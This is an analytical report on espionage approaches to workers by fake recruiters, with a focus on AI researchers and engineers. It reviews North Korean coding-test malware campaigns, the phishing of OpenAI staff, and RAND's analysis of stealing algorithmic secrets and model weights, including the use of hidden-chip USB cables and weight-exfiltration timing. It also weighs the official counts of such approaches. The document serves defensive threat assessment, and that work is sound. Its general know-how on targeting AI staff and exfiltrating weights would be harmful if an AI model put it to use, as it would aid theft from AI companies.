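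Between December 2025 and July 2026, the group infected at least 30,000 devices in 100 countries, or more than 120 a day. It took funds or credentials from about 7,000 cryptocurrency wallets. Greig puts the thefts at more than $10.5 million, and The Hacker News' *Contagious Interview Campaign Compromises 30,000 Devices, Steals $10.71M in Crypto* (2026) puts them at no less than $10.71 million. The higher figure works out to about $360 per infected device. The Ronin theft brought in about 50 times as much as these eight months, apparently through a single engineer. An operator who infects thousands of job seekers may therefore earn little from most of them and still profit if one works at a company like Sky Mavis.

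The difference between ESET's earlier "hundreds" of victims and the agencies' 30,000 devices doesn't show how fast the campaign grew, because ESET reported what its own researchers had observed, while the agencies could combine police investigations with information from several companies.

In these reports, AI companies are both bait and possible targets. WaterPlum used them as bait for applicants who might work anywhere, and the published figures do not show how many victims answered an AI-themed offer. Recorded Future listed the AI industry among PurpleBravo's potential victims. PurpleBravo uses some of the same malware as Contagious Interview, so the findings probably concern much the same operation. Engineers who want to move into AI, or between AI companies, are most likely to respond to AI-themed offers, and some of them already have access to valuable systems. But the losses reported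 so far are in cryptocurrency. The agencies also say the group collects sensitive information, which could include almost anything on an infected computer.

Two other campaigns in 2026 had no clear connection to AI. In June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *North Korean phishing scheme targets hundreds of workers* that another North Korean group, UNK_DeadDrop, was luring developers with fake jobs. In August, TechRadar's *This North Korean recruitment scam was so convincing it even fooled Google* described a new wave of Dream Job attacks that used a previously unknown software flaw and a new backdoor against defence and aerospace companies. The operators' fake websites had appeared at the top of search results, so an applicant who ignored a recruiter's link and searched for the site instead might still have reached one.

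In November, The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026) reported on an operation that used fake video calls. The reported method does not include a job offer, so the stolen sum should not be added to the losses from false recruitment.

### Money and secrets

North Korea uses fake recruiters both to spy and to steal money. The drone makers and security researchers it targeted had information that a state could use for its weapons or its hacking. The attackers stole cryptocurrency from Ronin, and NVISO describes Contagious Interview as mainly a way to raise revenue for the regime, though ESET thought espionage might be a secondary aim.

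Some operations combine espionage with theft. The In(ter)ception attackers collected company data and then tried to divert a customer's payment. ClearSky found that the Dream Job attackers collected information about companies' finances as well as their work, probably to steal money. It considered this combination unique to North Korea, which has been under heavy sanctions for years and needs foreign currency.

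The evidence that one state both spies and steals is stronger than the evidence that one team does both, because "Lazarus" may refer to several teams. ClearSky treats APT38 as another name for Lazarus and describes BlueNoroff as an affiliated subgroup. The FBI named Lazarus and APT38 together when it announced who had robbed Ronin. Four days later, CISA's *TraderTraitor*, a joint warning from American agencies about thefts from blockchain companies, listed Lazarus, APT38 and BlueNoroff as common names for a single group.

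North Korean teams share some of their tools and appear to share some of what they steal. ESET cites research by the security company Zscaler confirming that fraudsters used the identities of infected job seekers to get remote jobs. ESET concluded, with medium confidence, that the fake recruiters and fake applicants are separate groups that work together. Nobody has shown that the recruiters also pass stolen company passwords to North Korea's spies, but an employer that finds this malware on an engineer's laptop would be unwise to check only for missing cryptocurrency.

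## Known approaches to AI researchers and engineers

North Korea's fake recruiters contact developers of all kinds, some of whom probably work on AI. There is much less evidence of approaches aimed specifically at AI staff. For each of the main public cases, the table shows whether the targets included AI staff, whether someone used a false identity to build a relationship with them, and how good the evidence is that a state was responsible.

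| Case | AI staff among the targets? | Covert approach? | Evidence of a state's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiao network, 2024–25 | Not shown; one fake firm's website mentioned an AI researcher | No known contact with an AI researcher | Fair, but circumstantial |
| False student at Stanford, reported in 2025 | Apparently not; nearly all the students worked on China | Yes, if an intelligence service was behind it | Weak; the opinion of unnamed experts |
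| Malicious emails to OpenAI staff, 2024 | Yes | No, this was phishing | Fair for a link to China, weak for a government's role |
| Seduction in Silicon Valley, reported in 2025 | "Tech workers" in general | Yes, if the stories are true | Very weak |
| Munich lecture invitations, 2026 | Yes, according to prosecutors | Yes, if the allegations are true | Untested criminal allegations |
| False job applicants at Anthropic, 2026 | The company itself was the target | Only if an intelligence service wanted the access | None published |
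| Surveillance of Palantir staff, 2026 | Perhaps; it is a defence technology company | No | Criminal charges, not yet tested |
| North Korean coding tests, 2023–26 | Probably some | Yes | Strong |

The evidence is strongest for the coding tests, but the people who run them approach any developer they can reach and mostly steal cryptocurrency. The Munich case is the only one in which prosecutors name AI specialists among the people deceived, and they have not published how the contact began.

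### An AI researcher on a fake headhunter's website

Dustrategy, the fake headhunting firm in the Smiao network, once had three "case studies" on its website. According to FDD, they featured a networking specialist, a geopolitical risk analyst and an AI researcher, and had disappeared by 18 March 2025. FDD infers that Dustrategy probably wanted to recruit people with similar experience.

The network's job adverts give this inference some support. RiverMerge Strategies advertised for recruiters with good contacts in Washington, and Tsubasa Insight advertised for someone to analyse geopolitical risk, so two of the three case studies resemble jobs the network advertised. But none of the adverts FDD describes was for an AI researcher. A headhunter's case studies are also supposed to describe past successes, and whoever wrote these may have picked a fashionable job to make an invented firm look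 busy.

This page is very weak evidence that Dustrategy approached anyone in AI, since there is no advert, message or account from someone it contacted to support it. FDD analyst Max Lesser said the network had some interest in AI researchers, but he may have based that on little more than this page.

### The false student at Stanford

*Uncovering Chinese Academic Espionage at Stanford*, a 2025 investigation by the student newspaper The Stanford Review, describes someone who posed as a Stanford student under the name Charles Chen. Chen messaged "Anna" (a pseudonym), who was doing sensitive research on China, on social media.

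Chen first asked Anna about networking, then whether she spoke Mandarin. Chen sent her videos of Americans who had become famous in China and offered to pay for a trip to Beijing, sharing screenshots of a bank balance as proof of funds. Chen advised her to stay for only 24 to 144 hours, supposedly to avoid visa scrutiny, and to talk only on the Chinese version of the messaging app WeChat. Chen also knew things about her that she had never mentioned. Anna became seriously alarmed when Chen commented on one of her posts to ask her to delete screenshots of their conversations. She contacted the authorities, who found that Chen had no connection with Stanford and had spent years approaching students under slightly different names and personas.

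According to the Review, the authorities established that the persona was false, but the opinion that Chen probably worked for China's Ministry of State Security came from China experts who were helping Anna. The instructions about visas and WeChat and the choice of students who worked on China make more sense if Chen worked for an intelligence service, although a private individual with an obsession might also have pursued women for years with personal messages and displays of money.

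The case is poor evidence of how AI researchers and engineers are approached, because nearly all the students were women researching subjects related to China, and the Review does not describe Chen asking anyone about AI.

Elsewhere in the article, faculty members who would not give their names told the Review that China gathers research findings and methods at Stanford, particularly in AI and robotics, through civilians outside the intelligence services. Matthew Turpin, a former China director at the US National Security Council, said that Chinese students are rewarded for handing over information and that police interview the relatives of those who don't. If this is accurate, officials are coercing students openly rather than approaching them covertly. The Review interviewed more than a dozen people, most of them anonymously, and some of their reasoning is weak. For example, one faculty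 member was sure that Chinese students at Stanford have handlers because a former student had said that those at Edinburgh do.

Stanford University said in its *Statement in response to Stanford Review article* (2025) that it was looking into the reports and that it does no classified or secret research. The *Stanford Review* later clarified that Charles Chen was the name of a fictitious profile and did not refer to any current or former student.

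### Malicious emails to OpenAI staff

In the clearest case of someone targeting employees of a leading AI company, a hacking group known as SweetSpecter posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help, rather than as a recruiter. The group emailed a small number of OpenAI employees in May 2024. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), opening the attached file would have displayed a document listing ChatGPT error messages while installing malware in the background. The malware could take screenshots, copy data and run commands.

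OpenAI learned of the emails from what it calls a credible source. Its security systems had already blocked those sent to work addresses. The group had also written to some employees' personal accounts, and OpenAI does not explain what happened to those messages. The fake recruiters in Operation Dream Job preferred personal email because a company's filters don't normally protect it.

*Artificial Sweetener*, a report by the email security company Proofpoint, describes the same campaign without naming OpenAI. Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets in May 2024, all apparently connected with one leading American AI organisation, although the report's introduction mentions AI targets in universities, private industry and government. The attachment had the same name as the one OpenAI described, and OpenAI credits Proofpoint for its picture of the email, so the two reports should count as evidence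 of a single attack.

Proofpoint thinks the group probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, partly because the sender asked to be put in touch with "technical personnel". The link to China is less certain, because it rests largely on traces of Chinese in the malware and Proofpoint had no further intelligence to support it. OpenAI calls the group "suspected China-based", and neither company names an intelligence service. China has repeatedly denied American allegations that organisations in the country carry out cyberattacks (Fiegerman, 2024, *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*).

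Proofpoint also notes that the attack coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May about American efforts to limit Chinese access to generative AI. The report is unlikely to have prompted the attack, because Proofpoint first observed the malicious files that same day.

The one hint of recruitment is that ChatGPT accounts sharing SweetSpecter's infrastructure asked for variations on a job recruitment message the group had supplied. SweetSpecter was therefore probably using job offers as a lure somewhere, or planning to. But the accounts also asked which subjects would interest government employees, and OpenAI does not connect the recruitment message with its own staff.

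### Stories of seduction in Silicon Valley

In October 2025 The Times of London reported that Chinese and Russian agents were seducing American technology workers to obtain trade secrets. Other outlets quickly repeated the story. According to Ynetnews' *Chinese and Russian 'honeytrap' spies target US tech workers, report shows*, women posed as investors, researchers or romantic partners, and recruiters used LinkedIn and startup competitions.

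The most specific evidence in these retellings comes from James Mulvenon of Pamir Consulting, which advises American companies investing in China. He told The Times he was receiving an "enormous number" of sophisticated LinkedIn requests from what he called the same type of attractive young Chinese woman. NDTV, TechSpot and Ynetnews all rely on his account, so they do not independently confirm it.

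Mulvenon's quoted remarks do not show who sent the requests, and romance fraudsters and telemarketers also use false profiles. He is a consultant on China rather than an AI engineer, so any intelligence service that approached him might have wanted something unrelated to AI.

Euromaidan Press' *Former spy reveals how Chinese, Russian agents seduce Silicon Valley specialists* repeats claims made to the New York Post by Alia Roza, who describes herself as a former Russian spy. She said that isolation and stressful work make Silicon Valley staff vulnerable. This is a plausible reason why seduction might work, but it is not evidence that anyone has tried it on an AI researcher.

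Some intelligence services have used seduction, but hardly any of the young Chinese women who send LinkedIn requests can be spies, so treating them as suspects would mostly harm innocent people, including colleagues in the AI industry.

### What AI companies and governments have reported

AI companies have begun to discuss espionage publicly, but they seldom mention recruiters. The most concrete statement comes from Anthropic's filing before its stock market listing in November 2026. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. The company also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join.

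Companies use such filings to list many things that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. A statement about what has already happened deserves more weight, because investors could sue if it were false. But Anthropic was describing people who applied to it, not recruiters who contacted its staff, and the quoted statement does not identify who was behind the applicants.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it treats protecting its technology, data and people as "a matter of national importance". OpenAI and Anthropic have both hired from American intelligence agencies. In a job advert quoted by The American Prospect, Anthropic sought someone to track threats including "nation-state targeting of the AI sector". These precautions show that the companies are worried, but a sensible company might take them before anyone had approached its staff.

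The government warnings and website seizures of June 2026 mostly concerned people in or close to government and the armed forces, not AI staff. First-hand accounts of such approaches from AI workers are scarce. The blogger Trent's story of a supposed LG CNS recruiter comes close to one, but Trent thought the man was a scammer.

Prosecutors allege that a Russian man charged in November 2026 with spying on a Silicon Valley company followed one employee for nearly 30 miles and photographed laptop screens at cafés. Martin (2026), in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*, identifies the company as Palantir, whose software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia. The FBI recovered a notebook containing ten employees' addresses and an assessment of their strengths and weaknesses, according to Durns (2026), in *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley*.

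The surveillance could have been preparation for an approach, but Durns does not describe any fake job offer. The war also explains Russia's interest in Palantir at least as well as AI does.

### No known prosecution, and what that means

Searches of news coverage and official announcements up to early December 2026 found no prosecution that began with a fake recruiter contacting an employee of a leading AI lab, though they could have missed one. The absence of known cases is some evidence against frequent, successful recruitment, but how strong that evidence is depends on how often an approach leads to a public case.

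Suppose that each serious approach, meaning one in which the target at least begins to cooperate, has a 2% chance of leading to a public prosecution. This figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no prosecutions would then be:

- After 10 serious approaches: 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%
- After 50: 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%
- After 200: 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

On that assumption, the absence of known cases would make hundreds of serious approaches unlikely, but dozens would still be quite possible. If each approach had only a 0.5% chance of leading to a prosecution, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no cases even after 200 approaches.

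Approaches to AI staff may well be less likely to become public than approaches to officials. People with security clearances often have to report foreign contacts, and handing over a classified document is plainly a crime. An engineer without a clearance can delete an odd message and tell nobody. If she does tell her employer, the company can warn her colleagues without going to the police, and it may want to avoid publicity that would worry customers and investors.

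Cases also take time to appear. Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun about 13 months after the first message to the GE engineer David Zheng, and Australian police searched Alexander Csergo's home about 16 months after his first LinkedIn contact. If approaches to AI staff followed a similar timetable, some from 2023 or 2024 should have led to arrests by now, but most from 2026 would not have. Messages that engineers ignored would probably never lead to a prosecution.

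## Why a foreign service would approach AI staff

Even without a known prosecution, there is a case for thinking that foreign intelligence services would want to recruit people who work in AI. It rests on five premises:

1. AI staff know things that are worth having.
2. They can pass on some of it just by talking.
3. Strangers can easily find the right people.
4. AI staff receive so many real job offers that a false one looks normal.
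5. Most of them lack the clearance rules and reporting habits of government staff.

If all five are true, a service has a good reason to approach AI staff and an easy way to do it. It might still choose not to, because it can get much of the same knowledge in other ways.

### What AI staff know

Some AI researchers know how to train a model with much less computing power than their competitors need. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research institute RAND, cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company whose methods are a year ahead could match a rival's results using roughly a third of the computing power. The estimate covers published methods as well as secret ones, so it doesn't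 show how far ahead any company is.

Stolen model weights are more immediately useful than a stolen training method, because whoever has them can run the finished model without the team or money that went into building it. A training method is useful only to someone with chips, data and skilled engineers, but it can improve every model they build afterwards. A country with large AI companies, such as China, could use such a method directly, while North Korea might have to sell it.

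*Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, was an early argument for worrying about algorithmic secrets before model weights. It argued that the theft of GPT-4's weights would matter little, but that AI companies were already developing the methods behind far more powerful models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

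Knowing which experiments failed is valuable because it lets a developer skip them. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an outside estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that finding out what works can cost far more than the final run. A company's plans may be useful even to a government that never builds a model, since a release date or a large chip order would help it judge how quickly a rival is moving.

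Staff also know who has access to the model weights. RAND's earlier report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), explains that human intelligence operations often begin by identifying people who have access and are vulnerable or influential. An employee without access could still help a foreign service by describing colleagues who have it. Company AI tools may also let an employee find out more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to the company's code might reveal another team's methods to someone who isn't authorised to see them.

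### What they can tell and what they must copy

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a research centre at Georgetown University, told American senators that the weights of a leading model take up several terabytes, whereas an algorithmic secret might fit in a single sentence (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

Anyone stealing a model's weights has to take them as a file, which gives the company a chance to notice. If the weights take up four terabytes and each number takes two bytes, the file holds two trillion numbers. Reciting one every second would take more than 60,000 years, while copying the file over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about nine hours. Large datasets, chip designs and the tens of thousands of lines of code in a training system are also too big to pass on in conversation.

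A researcher could describe the main idea behind a new method in a casual conversation, or say which experiments failed, when the next model is due and who runs the servers. Participants in RAND's 2026 study thought that even the central idea of the transformer, the design behind most large language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A researcher could also photograph a page of settings, which is harder to remember, or send a password in a message, which might help an attacker reach the model's weights.

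RAND's two reports reflect this difference. The 2024 report covered bribery, extortion and seduction. For algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added six attack methods, including elicitation and recruiting or questioning former employees. The experts they consulted consistently treated human intelligence as the most serious threat.

That finding rests on the judgement of 20 specialists. Ten took part in a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the others contributed separately. They rated how feasible each method was, not how often anyone had used it. Even after hearing an idea, the recipient may need months of trial and error to make it work, recovering details that the source forgot to mention or didn't know were important.

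### How easily a stranger can find them

An AI paper names the people who worked on it, often with their employer. An appendix to RAND's 2026 report lists important techniques, such as saving memory and training models on human preferences, with footnotes naming the researchers who published each one. Public code and professional profiles can then show what those people did next. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that frontier AI researchers are a fairly small community who meet at conferences, so a service could approach a particular person there or wait for a useful conversation.

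Published papers show what people worked on in the past, but according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), new methods increasingly go unpublished for commercial reasons. This makes knowledge of those methods more valuable and the people who have it harder to identify. A profile that says only "research scientist" doesn't show whether its owner designs training methods or tests chatbots for offensive answers. A foreign service might have to approach several people before finding a useful one, or ask the first which colleagues to contact.

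### A false offer among real ones

RAND's 2024 report lists false offers of a business or academic relationship as a common way for adversaries to get into an organisation. Any payment can be for something like trying out a new product, so it need not look like a bribe.

A foreign service can also choose an identity that fits the target's opinions. Someone who thinks AI companies are too secretive might get a message from a supposed transparency campaigner, and someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might hear from a group claiming to want a slowdown. Many people in AI hold one of these views and discuss it publicly. A job offer is therefore only one possible cover, and perhaps a poor one for someone who is happy at work.

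There is less direct evidence that the volume of real offers provides cover. AI companies compete for staff, but there seems to be no public count of how many recruiters contact a typical researcher or how many of those messages the researcher checks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues support a broader version of the claim, arguing that researchers are used to openness and collaboration, and that the complexity of AI systems makes it easy to invent a plausible reason for a technical question. They also list fake research collaborations, consultancies, investors and acquisition talks as possible fronts. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*, reports that one group of hackers with links to China has already posed as an Anthropic employee to reach AI policy researchers.

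A small community also gives targets some protection. A researcher who hears from someone claiming to work at a well-known AI company can probably check with a mutual friend who works there. This won't help with a recruiter from an unfamiliar agency, because the people she knows may not have heard of a real one either.

### Clearance rules and reporting habits

Commercial background checks usually cover criminal records and past employment. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with US security clearances, for which investigators also look at finances, foreign contacts and travel. It argues that commercial checks can't show whether someone is open to blackmail or already in touch with a foreign intelligence service. Some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services, and they disclose that they could profit from several of the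 recommendations.

Reporting habits are harder to assess from outside. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place a duty to report relationships at the fourth of their five security levels, which is meant to stop most operations by the leading state agencies. They think most frontier AI companies may already have the measures in the lower levels, but expect the fourth to cause serious disruption and perhaps require government help. That suggests such a duty is still unusual in the industry, although the report does not survey what companies do.

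However, some AI companies are investing more in counterintelligence. Ma reports in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (2026) that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November 2026, compared with 14 in all of 2025 and nine in 2024. According to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), OpenAI has introduced strict counterintelligence training that covers seduction by spies. The premise was probably more accurate in 2024 than it is now, at least for the richest companies. Small startups and suppliers may have changed much less.

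Clearances also don't always prevent recruitment, since the army analyst Korbein Schultz was recruited while holding one. Reporting rules probably help most with people who are uneasy about a contact and would welcome a reason to tell someone.

### Why a service might not bother

Much of the knowledge is public, because universities and companies publish a great deal of AI research and outsiders can work out some methods by watching how a product behaves. An intelligence service that pays for a report on "current training methods" may get little more than a good student could find for free. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* supports the counterargument that companies withhold their best methods. But every example in RAND's appendix is a published technique, because nobody outside a company can list its secrets. The claim that today's unpublished methods are equally important is therefore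 partly a guess based on past ones.

**Competitors can learn from the models themselves.** In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one, which doesn't require recruiting an employee. Toner cites Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges, which Anthropic judged to be distillation attempts. Toner argues that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot copy a whole model. It also requires access to the model, so it can't reveal one that the company hasn't released, and it doesn't show which experiments failed. It does reduce the value of a source who could only describe what a released model can do.

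Probably the most serious objection is that **a foreign company can simply hire people**. Toner notes that algorithmic secrets often move between companies and countries in the heads of researchers who change jobs. A new employee can put a method into practice and correct mistakes, which is more useful than a written description. Changing jobs is normally legal if the employee respects their confidentiality agreement. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by the lawyers Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, describes several recent disputes in which companies have accused departing staff of taking secrets about their models to a competitor.

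Hiring cannot fully replace a source inside a company. The old employer knows the person has left and can cancel her passwords, change its plans or sue. She also stops learning about its work on her last day, whereas a source who stays can answer new questions. Some researchers would never move abroad or work for a company from a rival country, but might write a report for a consultancy that seems to be in London. No lawful job offer gives the new employer access to the old one's model weights. The option of hiring therefore weakens the case for using spies to obtain general expertise more than the case for using them to obtain current plans or access.

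**AI staff earn too much to be tempted by small fees.** The recruiters in the Five Eyes bulletin paid at most several thousand dollars per report. Ma reports that companies pay former spies $500,000 to protect their trade secrets. That figure is for security staff, but it gives an idea of what the industry can afford. At that salary, $4,000 is about two working days' pay, compared with more than three weeks' pay for someone earning $60,000.

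The usual fee for a short report is unlikely to tempt a well-paid senior researcher, though it is more likely to tempt lower-paid staff and contractors. An intelligence service could offer more, but a very large fee for a short report would look suspicious. Researchers might also help for reasons other than money. An ambitious researcher might value an invitation to advise investors, and one who disagrees with her employer might help for nothing.

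**The secrets can soon lose their value.** Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some methods give an advantage for only weeks, while others may remain uniquely valuable for years. Suppose a company's methods are a year ahead of everyone else's and the rest of the field advances at the average rate given earlier. On the first day, the methods would cut a rival's computing needs by a factor of 2.8, a saving of about 65%. If a service took ten months to ask for them, as Xu Yanjun did with David Zheng, and then got only what the researcher had known at the start, its country's companies would be two months ahead of the field instead of twelve. The methods would then cut their computing needs by a factor of only 2^(2/8), or about 1.2, a saving of about 16%.

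Information about a company's methods goes out of date, but a researcher who still works there could describe the newer methods as well. Outdated information is therefore a bigger problem for a service that buys one report or questions a former employee than for one that cultivates a source over several years. The risk of information going out of date also gives the service a reason to hurry, which would make its approach easier to notice.

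### Three possible targets

The premises don't apply equally to everyone who works on AI. The table compares a researcher in pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of building a language model), an engineer in a data centre, and a contractor who labels data by writing or grading example answers. The comparison is an inference from what each job normally involves, so it may not hold at every company.

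| | Pre-training researcher | Data-centre engineer | Data-labelling contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | Training methods, failed experiments, plans for the next model | Number and type of chips, power supply, maintenance and security routines | Skills the company wants to improve, instructions for grading answers |
| **Access** | Research code and internal documents, sometimes weights | The machines, perhaps including those that store weights | Usually only the labelling platform |
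| **Ease of approach** | Easy to find through papers and to flatter, but small fees mean little | Seldom writes papers, but a profile may give the employer and job | Already does paid tasks for clients and may welcome more |

If the service wants algorithmic secrets, the researcher is the best target. She can reveal a lot without copying anything, and her work gives a stranger an obvious subject for conversation. But she has the most to lose and is the most likely of the three to have had counterintelligence training.

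The engineer matters more to a service that wants a model's weights. RAND's 2024 report warns that encryption alone doesn't protect a system from an attacker who can physically reach it, since the attacker can install something that captures data when an authorised person next logs in. A USB cable with a hidden chip that does this costs as little as $180. The engineer may not work for the AI company, because cloud providers and maintenance firms also have staff in the buildings that house these systems.

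A recruiter would find it harder to disguise his request to the engineer, though. He could pass off a question about how companies choose a cooling system as consulting, but not a request to plug in a device. He might get round this by presenting the device as a product to test, or by sending malware to the engineer's laptop. He could also settle for information such as the number of chips, which helps an outsider estimate the size of a model.

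Contractors are probably the easiest to recruit and know the least. A set of grading instructions might show that a company is trying to improve its model's legal reasoning, but not how it trains the model. Several contractors on different projects could together reveal more of the company's priorities. But a service that wants the data itself would do better to hack the supplier. In the spring of 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a major provider of training data to leading American AI companies, and no single contractor could have described more than a tiny part of it. Toner thinks much of the stolen data could help to train advanced models.

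## What the official counts of approaches measure

There seems to be no public count of approaches to AI staff, which makes it harder to judge whether foreign services target them. Articles and security briefings instead repeat a few national totals, which include people in many occupations. The table shows what each total covers, according to officials or press accounts of their reports.

| Source of the figure | What it counts | Period | Platform | State named |
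|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, December 2017 | More than 10,000 citizens whom fake profiles tried to contact | Found between January and October 2017 | Mainly LinkedIn | China |
| France, October 2018 (leaked) | About 4,000 people targeted | "Recent years" | LinkedIn and Viadeo | China |
| Britain, April 2021 | More than 10,000 cases | Five years | Professional networking sites | None |
| Britain, July 2021 | Over 10,000 disguised approaches | Not given | Professional networking sites | None for this figure |
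| Britain, May 2022 | Over 10,000 people targeted | "The last year" | Sites such as LinkedIn and Facebook | None |
| Britain, October 2023 | More than 20,000 people approached | Not given | Sites like LinkedIn | China |

None of these totals is a count of people who replied.

### Germany and France

Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, set up a task force in early 2017 to examine fake profiles on social networks. Grieshaber (2017) reports in *German intelligence warns of increased Chinese cyberspying* that the BfV believed Chinese agents had targeted more than 10,000 Germans, mainly on LinkedIn. The agents posed as consultants, headhunters or researchers. The BfV showed journalists eight of the most prolific profiles, which had hundreds of contacts.

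The German news agency dpa is clearer about what was counted. It reported in *Massive Spionage Chinas über soziale Netzwerke* that investigators found attempts to contact more than 10,000 German citizens. The BfV was therefore counting people rather than messages, and its total may include people who never opened the invitation. Meyer (2017) writes in *LinkedIn Is China's Newest Espionage Tool, German Spies Warn* that the profiles had "made contact with" at least 10,000 Germans, which could suggest that the Germans answered.

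It is also unclear when the approaches happened. Techdirt, quoting Reuters, describes the total as the result of nine months of research, but a profile that investigators found in 2017 could have been sending invitations for years. The total works out to about 1,100 approaches a month if they all happened during those nine months, but fewer than 300 a month if they were spread over three years.

In August 2018, *U.S. Government Thinks China Is Using LinkedIn to Enlist American Spies* (Rodriguez, 2018) wrongly described the 10,000 Germans as government workers. The mistake may have arisen because the BfV's head had said that the campaign was aimed particularly at parliaments, ministries and government agencies.

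The French figure comes from a leaked report that France's domestic and foreign intelligence services, the DGSI and DGSE, sent the government on 19 October 2018. The newspaper Le Figaro obtained it. According to Bloomberg's *French Are Target of Widespread Spying by Chinese, Figaro Says*, there were about 4,000 targets, including 1,700 from national institutions, and the Chinese had compromised several hundred people. Chinascope, summarising a Taiwanese account of the article, describes the 4,000 as managers whom Chinese agents had contacted through LinkedIn or Viadeo, another professional network.

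Later accounts differ about what happened after the first contact. ClearanceJobs' *China sucks secrets out of France via LinkedIn* (2018) reports that hundreds of people took part in "consulting contracts" and "fake interviews" and shared classified information or company secrets. Swarajya's *Crouching HR, Hidden Dragon* first says spies "lured" 4,000 French leaders, but then puts the number taken in by offers in the hundreds. Treating the 4,000 as people taken in would overstate the operation's success roughly tenfold.

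### Britain's changing figure

Accounts of the British figure differ on whether it counts cases, people or approaches. In April 2021 MI5 said it knew of more than 10,000 cases over five years in which "malicious profiles" had approached UK nationals, and that this was probably a conservative estimate (Dunton (2021), *Civil servants warned of spying link to social media contacts*). The BBC's *MI5 warns of spies using LinkedIn to trick staff into spilling secrets* gives the figure as at least 10,000 people and adds that the site was LinkedIn, which MI5 had not named. In July MI5's head, Ken McCallum, spoke of over 10,000 "disguised approaches" (MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update 2021* (2021)).

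If three fake recruiters write to the same engineer, a count of people rises by one and a count of approaches rises by three. MI5 has not explained how many "cases" it would record.

McCallum did not link the figure to a particular state. Later in the speech he said that the activity MI5 dealt with came mostly from Russia, China and Iran, but he meant state threats in general. Vumetric's *LinkedIn was vector for 10,000 hostile state recruiting efforts against Brits* (2021) had already attributed the approaches to Chinese and Russian intelligence. ITPro's *MI5 chief warns public of growing cyber espionage threat* called them "cyber espionage incidents", a term that suggests hacking more than invitations to connect.

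In May 2022, *New app to counter malicious approaches online*, a British government announcement, gave the period as one year instead of five. It said spies and others had targeted over 10,000 UK nationals "in the last year". The same page quotes McCallum's figure of over 10,000 approaches without giving a time period.

The announcement probably gives the wrong period. If MI5 had found another 10,000 cases in a year, the total would have reached about 20,000 by May 2022, leaving room for very few new cases in the 17 months before McCallum's 2023 figure of more than 20,000. That figure covers only China, however, so it may leave out some of the earlier cases.

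McCallum gave that figure in October 2023. According to the BBC's *MI5 head warns of 'epic scale' of Chinese espionage*, he said that suspected Chinese agents had approached over 20,000 people in Britain, double the previously reported number. The BBC also reported a separate warning to tens of thousands of British businesses that others might steal their innovations. Mining Technology's *Over 20,000 UK businesses at risk of Chinese espionage, warns MI5 chief* confused the two. Its headline applies the 20,000 figure to businesses, and its first sentence applies it to "people and businesses" that spies had already approached.

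No newer national total seems to have replaced these figures. The DGSI returned to the subject in *Approches malveillantes sur les réseaux sociaux professionnels* (2025), which describes anonymised cases. For the United States, Rodriguez said in 2018 that it was unclear how many people the Chinese had reached.

### Are there 330 new cases a month?

If the two main British figures are running totals of the same thing, MI5 found about 10,000 new cases in the 30 months from April 2021 to October 2023:

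(20,000 − 10,000) ÷ 30 ≈ 330 a month

Briefly's *China's power play*, which reposts a press analysis from November 2025, attributes to McCallum a rate of 10,000 cases over two and a half years, or about 330 a month. The first 10,000 took five years, or about 170 a month, so the rate would have doubled. The BBC's report gives only the total, so someone may have calculated the rate later by subtraction. The trend reverses if the comparison starts from the government's 2022 announcement, because 10,000 cases in one year would be about 830 a month, and the rate would then have fallen steeply to 330.

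Even with the right periods, the result is very rough. If "more than 10,000" could be as high as 14,000, and "more than 20,000" as high as 24,000, the increase was between 6,000 and 14,000, or roughly 200 to 470 a month.

The totals may also measure different things. The 2021 figure covered hostile states in general, while the 2023 figure covered only China. If 7,000 of the first 10,000 cases involved China (an invented figure), cases involving China rose by 13,000, or about 430 a month. The unit also changed, from cases or approaches to people. If the later total also covers only the previous five years, some of the oldest cases will have dropped out, so MI5 must have found more than 10,000 new ones.

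### From first contact to harm

The official totals mostly cover the first stage, when someone receives a false invitation. The recipient may ignore it, or may reply but stop as soon as the recruiter asks for a report. Meyer quotes the BfV's description of the usual method, in which the recruiters eventually invite the target to China and start gathering intelligence there.

| Stage | Public number |
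|---|---|
| A false profile tries to contact someone | The German, French and British totals |
| The target accepts or replies | None; in 2021 the BBC reported that a "large number" of the British targets were thought to have engaged at first |
| The target accepts paid work, a gift or a trip | None, except perhaps the French "several hundred" |
| The target supplies information that is not public | None, except perhaps the same French people |
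| The information causes harm | None |

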